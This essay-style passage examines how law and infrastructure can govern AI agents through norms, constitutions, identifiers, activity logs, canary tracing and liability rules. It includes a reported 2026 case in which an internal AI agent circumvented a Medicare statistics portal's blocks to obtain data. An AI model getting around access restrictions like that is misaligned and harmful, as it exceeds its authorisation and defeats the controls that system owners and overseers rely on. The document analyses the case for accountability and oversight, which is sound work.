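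Law has the advantage of being public, and courts can settle what it means. But it does not forbid everything a community condemns, and breaking a sacred vase may carry no greater legal penalty than breaking any other. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) raises the further difficulties that present training methods may not keep up with more capable systems, that laws made for people may not suit them, and that these systems may come to influence the laws meant to restrain them.

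Another method is a model constitution, a written set of principles that a developer trains its model to follow. Anthropic introduced a version called Constitutional AI in 2022. A constitution could leave out specifics such as vases and tell the model to behave as a considerate professional would in the same place and situation, much as a contract uses the word "reasonable". The model could work out the rest from its training. The results of Strimling and colleagues make this more credible than it would have been in 2018. Better value learning might also help. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) recommends richer "thick models" of what people value, but for guiding institutions as well as AI systems.

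Hadfield and colleagues reply that an agent cannot rely only on reasoning from principles it has been given. Adam Smith developed the impartial spectator to oppose philosophers who treated morality rather like mathematics, and he thought people learned to judge conduct by living among others. Wynn and colleagues object that training aims at a fixed target while norms keep changing. An advocate of constitutions could answer that an agent can use a search engine to read this week's court rulings, and that a developer can revise the constitution. This works for changes that people write about, but it helps less with unwritten local rules like those the newcomers in Wynn and colleagues' work failed to learn.

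The two sides are closer than they appear, because the conjecture requires only normative resources from outside the reward designed for a particular application. A language model learns from text written by millions of people who had no part in designing the reward. If that text counts as such a resource, a model with a constitution may already meet the condition, and the conjecture rules out very little. The main disagreement is over the later work's stronger claim that agents need continuing access to a community's institutions.

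The best argument for that claim concerns authority more than accuracy. When a community has not yet decided a question, a model has no verdict to predict, so somebody has to make the decision. Hadfield and colleagues want democratic procedures to determine who makes it, as they do for judges and juries, and they object to panels selected by AI developers. If a developer's constitution settles whether AI agents may advertise expensive gadgets to people in debt, the answer will apply in every shop that uses the model, even though the people in debt had no vote on it.

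## Kolt's case for inclusivity, visibility and liability

An institution that tells an AI agent what a community condemns helps only if the agent acts on what it is told. Kolt's proposals depend less on the agent. He argues that incentives, monitoring and sanctions have no simple equivalents for AI agents. Instead of adapting these remedies haphazardly, he would build new legal and technical infrastructure based on inclusivity, visibility and liability. These principles roughly correspond to the old remedies, though he does not match them one by one.

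| Principle | What it requires | Remedy it makes up for | Who would carry it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusivity | Agents that take account of people besides their user | Incentives | Developers and legislators |
| Visibility | Knowing which agents act, for whom, and what they did | Monitoring | Developers, platforms, auditors and regulators |
| Liability | A person or firm that pays for harm | Sanctions | Legislators and courts |

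Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want norms to inform the agent's choices, so that a robot walks around the vase because it predicts that people would condemn breaking it. Kolt's infrastructure mainly governs the people and firms behind the robot. It would identify who sent the robot, preserve a record of the accident and make somebody pay for the vase. This works even if the robot does not take norms into account, but much of it takes effect only after the vase is broken. The two proposals complement each other, since developers who expect to pay for broken vases have a reason to build robots that can recognise which vases people hold sacred.

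### Inclusivity and the people an agent affects

AI researchers have traditionally asked how to make one AI agent pursue one person's goals, which Kolt calls "single-single" alignment. He thinks solving this would leave a serious problem unsolved. An agent that ran an online business exactly as its owner wished might still charge some customers unfairly high prices or buy goods that do great environmental damage. If the owner were a fraudster, a more loyal agent would do more harm. Kolt also cites Paula Dalley's observation that delegation lets an enterprise expand, which increases the risk it poses to the public.

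The classical remedies do little for outsiders because they all try to align the agent with the principal. A commission that perfectly aligned a salesman with his employer would make him as willing as the employer to mislead customers.

Kolt looks for guidance in the law on agents with several principals. A trustee, for example, may have to deal impartially with all the beneficiaries of a trust. An agent can also ask every principal to consent to a conflict of interest, but Kolt considers this impractical for a popular AI system that may have millions of them. The comparison is also limited because a trustee serves the beneficiaries of the trust, whereas a customer who pays too much never appointed the shop's agent and may not know it exists.

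Kolt asks whose interests an AI agent should serve and leaves the question open. The user is the obvious answer, but her interests may be inconsistent or change over time. The developer has invested heavily and may expect some benefit too. Kolt also suggests that an agent might serve an abstract purpose instead of any particular person.

In one of Kolt's examples, a buyer's agent negotiates with a seller's agent run by the same company. Suppose a heater costs the seller $60 and is worth $100 to the buyer. Any price in between benefits both. The company may know both limits, and if it takes 2 per cent of the price, it earns $1.90 from a sale at $95 but $1.30 at $65. A duty of impartiality does not determine the price, and each customer wanted an advocate. The company could keep the two agents' information separate and charge a fixed fee, which would protect both customers without deciding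 who should get the better deal.

Serving many interests can also make an agent harder to hold to account. Lina Khan and David Pozen, whom Kolt cites, warn that a fiduciary with sharply opposed loyalties "teeters on the edge of contradiction". If a shop's profits fell, the agent's developer could say that the agent had been protecting the environment, and the shop's owner would struggle to tell whether that was true. A narrower version of inclusivity avoids much of this difficulty. The agent would work for its user within published limits that protect other people, as a taxi driver takes a passenger to her destination but does not run red lights.

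Developers would have to train their agents to respect such limits. Kolt cites work by Saffron Huang and colleagues on a process that lets the public contribute to the principles a language model learns. Legislators would have to deal with problems that no single developer controls, such as collusion between the agents of rival shops.

### What visibility adds to monitoring

Visibility, in Kolt's sense, extends beyond an owner monitoring her agent by reading its log. Customers, other companies, auditors and regulators also need information to find problems, step in before harm spreads, and learn which rules work. A court needs it to decide whether a particular agent caused a particular loss.

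AI agents can leave fuller records than employees do, but outsiders see little of those records. Leading companies also disclose only limited information about their agents' design and safety testing. Kolt therefore supports proposals to give outside auditors more access, including to code and training data.

Kolt draws on *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan and colleagues, 2024), which he co-wrote, for ways to learn what agents do in use. The paper examines agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan and colleagues, 2025), a later paper that Hadfield co-wrote, adds systems for shaping how agents interact and for remedying the harm they do. It compares such infrastructure to HTTPS, the protocol that secures connections to websites.

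### From an action to a responsible person

To see how the parts would work together, suppose a shop's AI agent orders 500 heaters from a supplier.

The agent first presents an identifier, so the supplier knows that it is dealing with an AI agent and which one. The identifier can be a digital signature. Software signs the order with a secret key, and the supplier checks the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if somebody has altered the order or signed it with a different key. *Visibility into AI Agents* treats identifiers as a broader form of watermark, because they cover an agent's use of outside tools and services as well as the text and images it produces.

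The supplier also needs to know that someone is responsible for the order. Attribution links the agent to a person or company, but it need not make the shop owner's name public. The identifier could contain an account number that only the developer can match to her, and the developer could disclose her name if a court ordered it.

Each company then records the time, the agent, the action and the permission the agent relied on. If the shop, the supplier and the courier use the same order number, an investigator can follow the order from one company's records to the next. Real-time monitoring uses the same information while the agent is acting, for example to alert the owner when an agent that normally orders 20 heaters orders 500.

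Finally, some of the agent's actions can be reversed. The supplier might hold unusual orders for a day so that the owner can cancel them for free. After dispatch, she can still return the heaters, but somebody has to pay for transport. Irreversible actions, such as sending out a customer list, still need approval beforehand.

Companies have built several of these parts. Google's Agent2Agent protocol, introduced in 2025, lets an agent publish a description of its abilities and how to reach it. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, from the same year, has users sign "mandates" that record what they have authorised an agent to buy. Neither is a general register of who is responsible for which agent. A valid signature shows which key signed the order, but not whether the agent understood its instructions or whether 500 heaters was a sensible number.

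*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes another method, in which the victim plants a distinctive piece of text, called a canary, where an unidentified agent will read it. The company that supplies the agent can then search its records for the canary and find the account responsible. The paper reports near-perfect results with a fixed string of characters when nobody is trying to evade detection. Against someone who filters or rewrites what the agent reads, it uses canaries that survive paraphrase, so that removing them also makes the agent worse at its task. Agents do not all have to be registered in advance, but the supplier must keep records and be willing to search them. The method therefore cannot trace a criminal who runs a freely available model on his own computer, because no supplier has records of that use.

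Companies may not agree on common identifiers on their own, since each gains little until others adopt them. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) therefore recommends that governments support standards for identifiers, including ones that show which developer is accountable.

### Who should pay

Because fines may not deter an AI agent, Kolt would impose liability on the people and companies that build or use it. Liability compensates victims and gives these people and companies, who do respond to penalties, a reason to take care.

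Suppose 1,000 shops use the same AI agent. In each shop, the agent has a 2 per cent chance each year of selling a recalled heater and causing a fire that does $50,000 of damage. The average harm is $1,000 a year per shop, or $1 million in total. For $100,000 a year, the developer could connect the agent to a list of recalls, which would lower the chance to 0.5 per cent. A shop owner could get the same reduction by checking the stock herself, for $1,500 a year.

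| Who pays for the fires | Precaution taken | Yearly cost of precautions and fires |
|---|---|---|
| The victims | None | $1,000,000 |
| Each shop owner | None, because $1,500 of checking saves her only $750 | $1,000,000 |
| The developer | Recall list, which costs $100,000 and saves $750,000 | $350,000 |

The agent's motives are the same in every row, and it becomes safer only when liability falls on the party that can make it safer at low cost.

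The developer would install the recall list even if the shop owners were liable, as long as owners could tell which agents have the list and whether it works. Each owner would save $750 a year by using an agent with the list, so together they would be willing to cover the developer's $100,000. If owners can't tell, a developer whose list is missing or faulty can charge the same price as a careful one. Liability for users therefore works better when visibility is good.

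Developers should not pay for every harm, however. If an owner switches off the recall check to get rid of old stock, only she could have prevented the fire. Making the developer pay would remove her reason to leave the check on.

Kolt proposes to allocate liability by asking who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to remedy it. Courts could look at who had the results of safety tests, who could change the agent, and who had money. These criteria can point to different parties, and Kolt does not rank them. If a two-person start-up builds an agent and a supermarket chain uses it, the start-up may be better able to prevent accidents while only the chain can pay for them. Making both companies liable would protect the victims and give the chain a reason to examine the start-up's work before buying it.

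He prefers this test to one based on blame because many companies share responsibility for an AI agent, and each can blame the others or the agent's autonomy. Agency law could make the problem worse if courts applied it unchanged. A person's liability for an agent often depends on how much control she has over it, so, as Oliver points out, operators of AI could avoid liability by giving up control. For example, an owner who approved every payment would be responsible for a fraudulent one, but she might avoid that responsibility by never looking at the payments.

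The Restatement also contains a more useful rule, which makes principals liable for negligence in selecting, training, retaining or supervising an agent. Applied to AI, it could reach a shop owner who chose an agent with a known fault as well as the developer that trained it. But the Restatement limits liability to foreseeable harm, and Kolt doubts that this limit suits agents whose behaviour is so hard to predict. A court could soften the limit by asking whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable. Any developer of a shop agent can foresee that it might sell something dangerous, even if nobody predicted the exact steps by which it would sell a recalled heater.

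Agency law's standard of care requires an agent with special skills to use them, so an agent built for pharmacies would have to meet a higher standard in a pharmacy than a general assistant would. Kolt worries that this would lead large developers to avoid building specialised agents and leave them to companies with fewer resources. One solution is to set the standard by the job instead of the product, so that a general assistant doing a pharmacist's work would have to meet the standard for pharmacists. Ayres and Balkin similarly argue that nobody should be able to lower their duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI agent.

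### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was using the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent failed to get non-public data from another government body, then turned to the portal, which belongs to Services Australia. When the portal blocked some of its requests, the agent got around the restrictions. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that OpenAI found no evidence of access to patient records.

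| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June (still 18 June in UTC) | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the vulnerability exists | 88 |

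Better use of records would have helped most with the first 54 days. OpenAI had the records, since it later found the breach by reviewing billions of agent evaluation and training runs, but nobody was watching for such behaviour at the time. In October, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary committee that OpenAI now monitors models live during tests and that an alarm sounds if they use the internet in an unexpected way. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026) reports that Kwon said this had allowed the company to notify the state of New South Wales of another unauthorised access within 48 hours. That is much faster than 83 days, but it is one case and the company's own account.

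An identifier would probably have made less difference, because Services Australia had not noticed the intrusion and so was not looking for whoever was responsible. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, wanted investigators to find out why government systems had not detected it. An identifier might have helped if the portal could have automatically warned OpenAI when the agent started working around refusals. But a register that covered only products on sale would have left this agent out, because it was still internal to OpenAI.

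For the other 29 days before the email, OpenAI knew about the breach but did not report it, and it had no legal duty to do so. Better technology would not have shortened that delay. OpenAI then wrote to an address meant for public tips, where the message waited almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office and several security bodies did not learn of the breach until nine days after the email. For a duty to report to work, someone must therefore be ready to receive the report.

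OpenAI seems unlikely to face any financial liability for the breach, even though it was the developer, the deployer and the user, had the most power to prevent the breach, and had ample resources to pay for it. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* says that the agent broke no current law, and that the police had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Arab 48's *اختراق نفّذه وكيل ذكاء اصطناعي يدفع أستراليا إلى تشديد قواعد السلامة* (2026), which relies on the Associated Press, describes the legal position as unclear.

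Even a clear right to compensation would have given OpenAI little reason to be more careful. The agent copied statistics that identified nobody, so the loss was mostly officials' time. Compensation depends on the damage actually done, but an agent that gets past the same kind of restriction elsewhere might do far more. A penalty for failing to report, by contrast, can apply even when the breach does little damage.

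Liability can also discourage a company from reporting a breach. Suppose a breach has a 90 per cent chance of staying secret, and a company caught hiding it would pay $10 million. Hiding it costs the company $1 million on average, so if reporting it promptly would cost more than that, the company does better to hide it. The law can lower the penalty for companies that report, raise it for those that conceal, or make discovery more likely through audits. HeadTopics reports that under Australia's plans, companies that report on time should receive some protection from penalties.

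### What the law already supplies

By December 2026, Australia had announced rules on reporting but had not enacted them. The government had accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the Medicare breach, but the one on reporting was only to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Albanese has gone further and promised a duty to report and a regulator that can impose significant penalties. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* says the government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic have both told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a reporting law, and acknowledged that notifying was at their own discretion.

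According to Arab 48, companies would also have to secure their models, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluations and publish their safety frameworks. The review asked the government to study a criminal offence of failing to prevent serious misconduct by an AI system. This would follow Kolt's logic closely, since it would penalise a company for what its agent did, whether or not the agent had a guilty mind.

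The European Union's AI Act has more detailed duties, but the main ones, which cover "high-risk" systems such as software that selects job applicants, do not apply yet. Providers will have to design these systems to keep records and allow human oversight, and the companies that use them will have to monitor how they work. Kolt notes that the Act also places obligations on anyone who substantially modifies certain systems, which helps when several companies have shaped one agent. The National Law Review reported that an amending law, in force since July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Even then, many ordinary shop agents would fall outside the high-risk category.

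American measures focus more on auditors. Illinois's SB 315 deals with audits, and California's measure is a registry of auditors. In September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press described it as a way for the companies to police themselves. The accord is voluntary, so a company that ignored it would face embarrassment but no legal penalty.

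All this does more for visibility than for liability. An audit may reveal that a company's agents are unsafe, and a regulator may fine the company, but neither compensates the person whose house burned down. She still has to rely on negligence and product liability law, with the problems of proof and foreseeability that Kolt describes. Inclusivity gets even less attention, apart from rules that protect outsiders from particular harms.

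### Objections and replies

Detailed records of an agent's actions can expose its user's private life. A shopping agent's log could reveal an illness, a pregnancy or a plan to leave a spouse, and whoever holds millions of such logs gains considerable power. *Visibility into AI Agents* recognises both dangers. The risk would be lower if separate companies held the records and disclosed them only for specific investigations. *Who Owns This Agent?* also shows that an agent can be traced without constantly exposing its owner's identity. But any stored record can leak, so the law should also limit how long companies keep it.

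Storing an agent's records costs little. If an agent handles 1,000 orders a day in 50 steps each, and every step takes two kilobytes, a year's records come to about 37 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. The main expense is reading them, as in any monitoring. Audits are a heavier burden on small firms. A $200,000 audit takes 0.02 per cent of the revenue of a company with $1 billion in sales, but 20 per cent for one with $1 million. Lawmakers could require audits only of large developers, whose agents many small firms use anyway.

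Criminals will not register their agents, but identifiers can still help if websites give identified agents more access, such as by letting them place large orders without delay. Refusing all unidentified agents would be harder to justify. A public statistics portal, for example, exists for anyone who wants to use it, and people without an AI agent would have to prove that they were human. An identifier also does not keep out an agent that breaks in, so websites will need ordinary security however good the register is.

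Liability could also drive useful agents off the market, especially when the people who benefit do not pay. Suppose an agent brings each user $10 of benefit a month and does $2 of harm to other people, while the developer charges $1. If the developer has to pay for the harm, it loses $1 a month on each user, but it can raise the price to $3 and users will still pay because the agent is worth $10 to them. The developer of a free agent that helps scientists find treatments has no such income, and might shut the agent down under full liability even though it does far more good than harm. A public subsidy or a limit on damages could keep the agent running, although a limit also weakens the developer's incentive to take care.

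The hardest objection is the judgment-proof problem, which affects a start-up with little money as much as a poor courier. Compulsory insurance would help. If there is a 1 per cent chance each year of a $5 million loss, full cover would cost about $50,000 a year plus the insurer's expenses. An insurer that charged less for agents with good safety records would give the start-up a reason to improve before anything went wrong. But to set the price, the insurer needs to know how often such agents cause harm, which requires the reporting that Australia now plans. No insurer or developer could pay for a catastrophe that cost trillions of dollars, so for harm on that scale governments would have to rely on rules that apply before a company trains or releases an agent.
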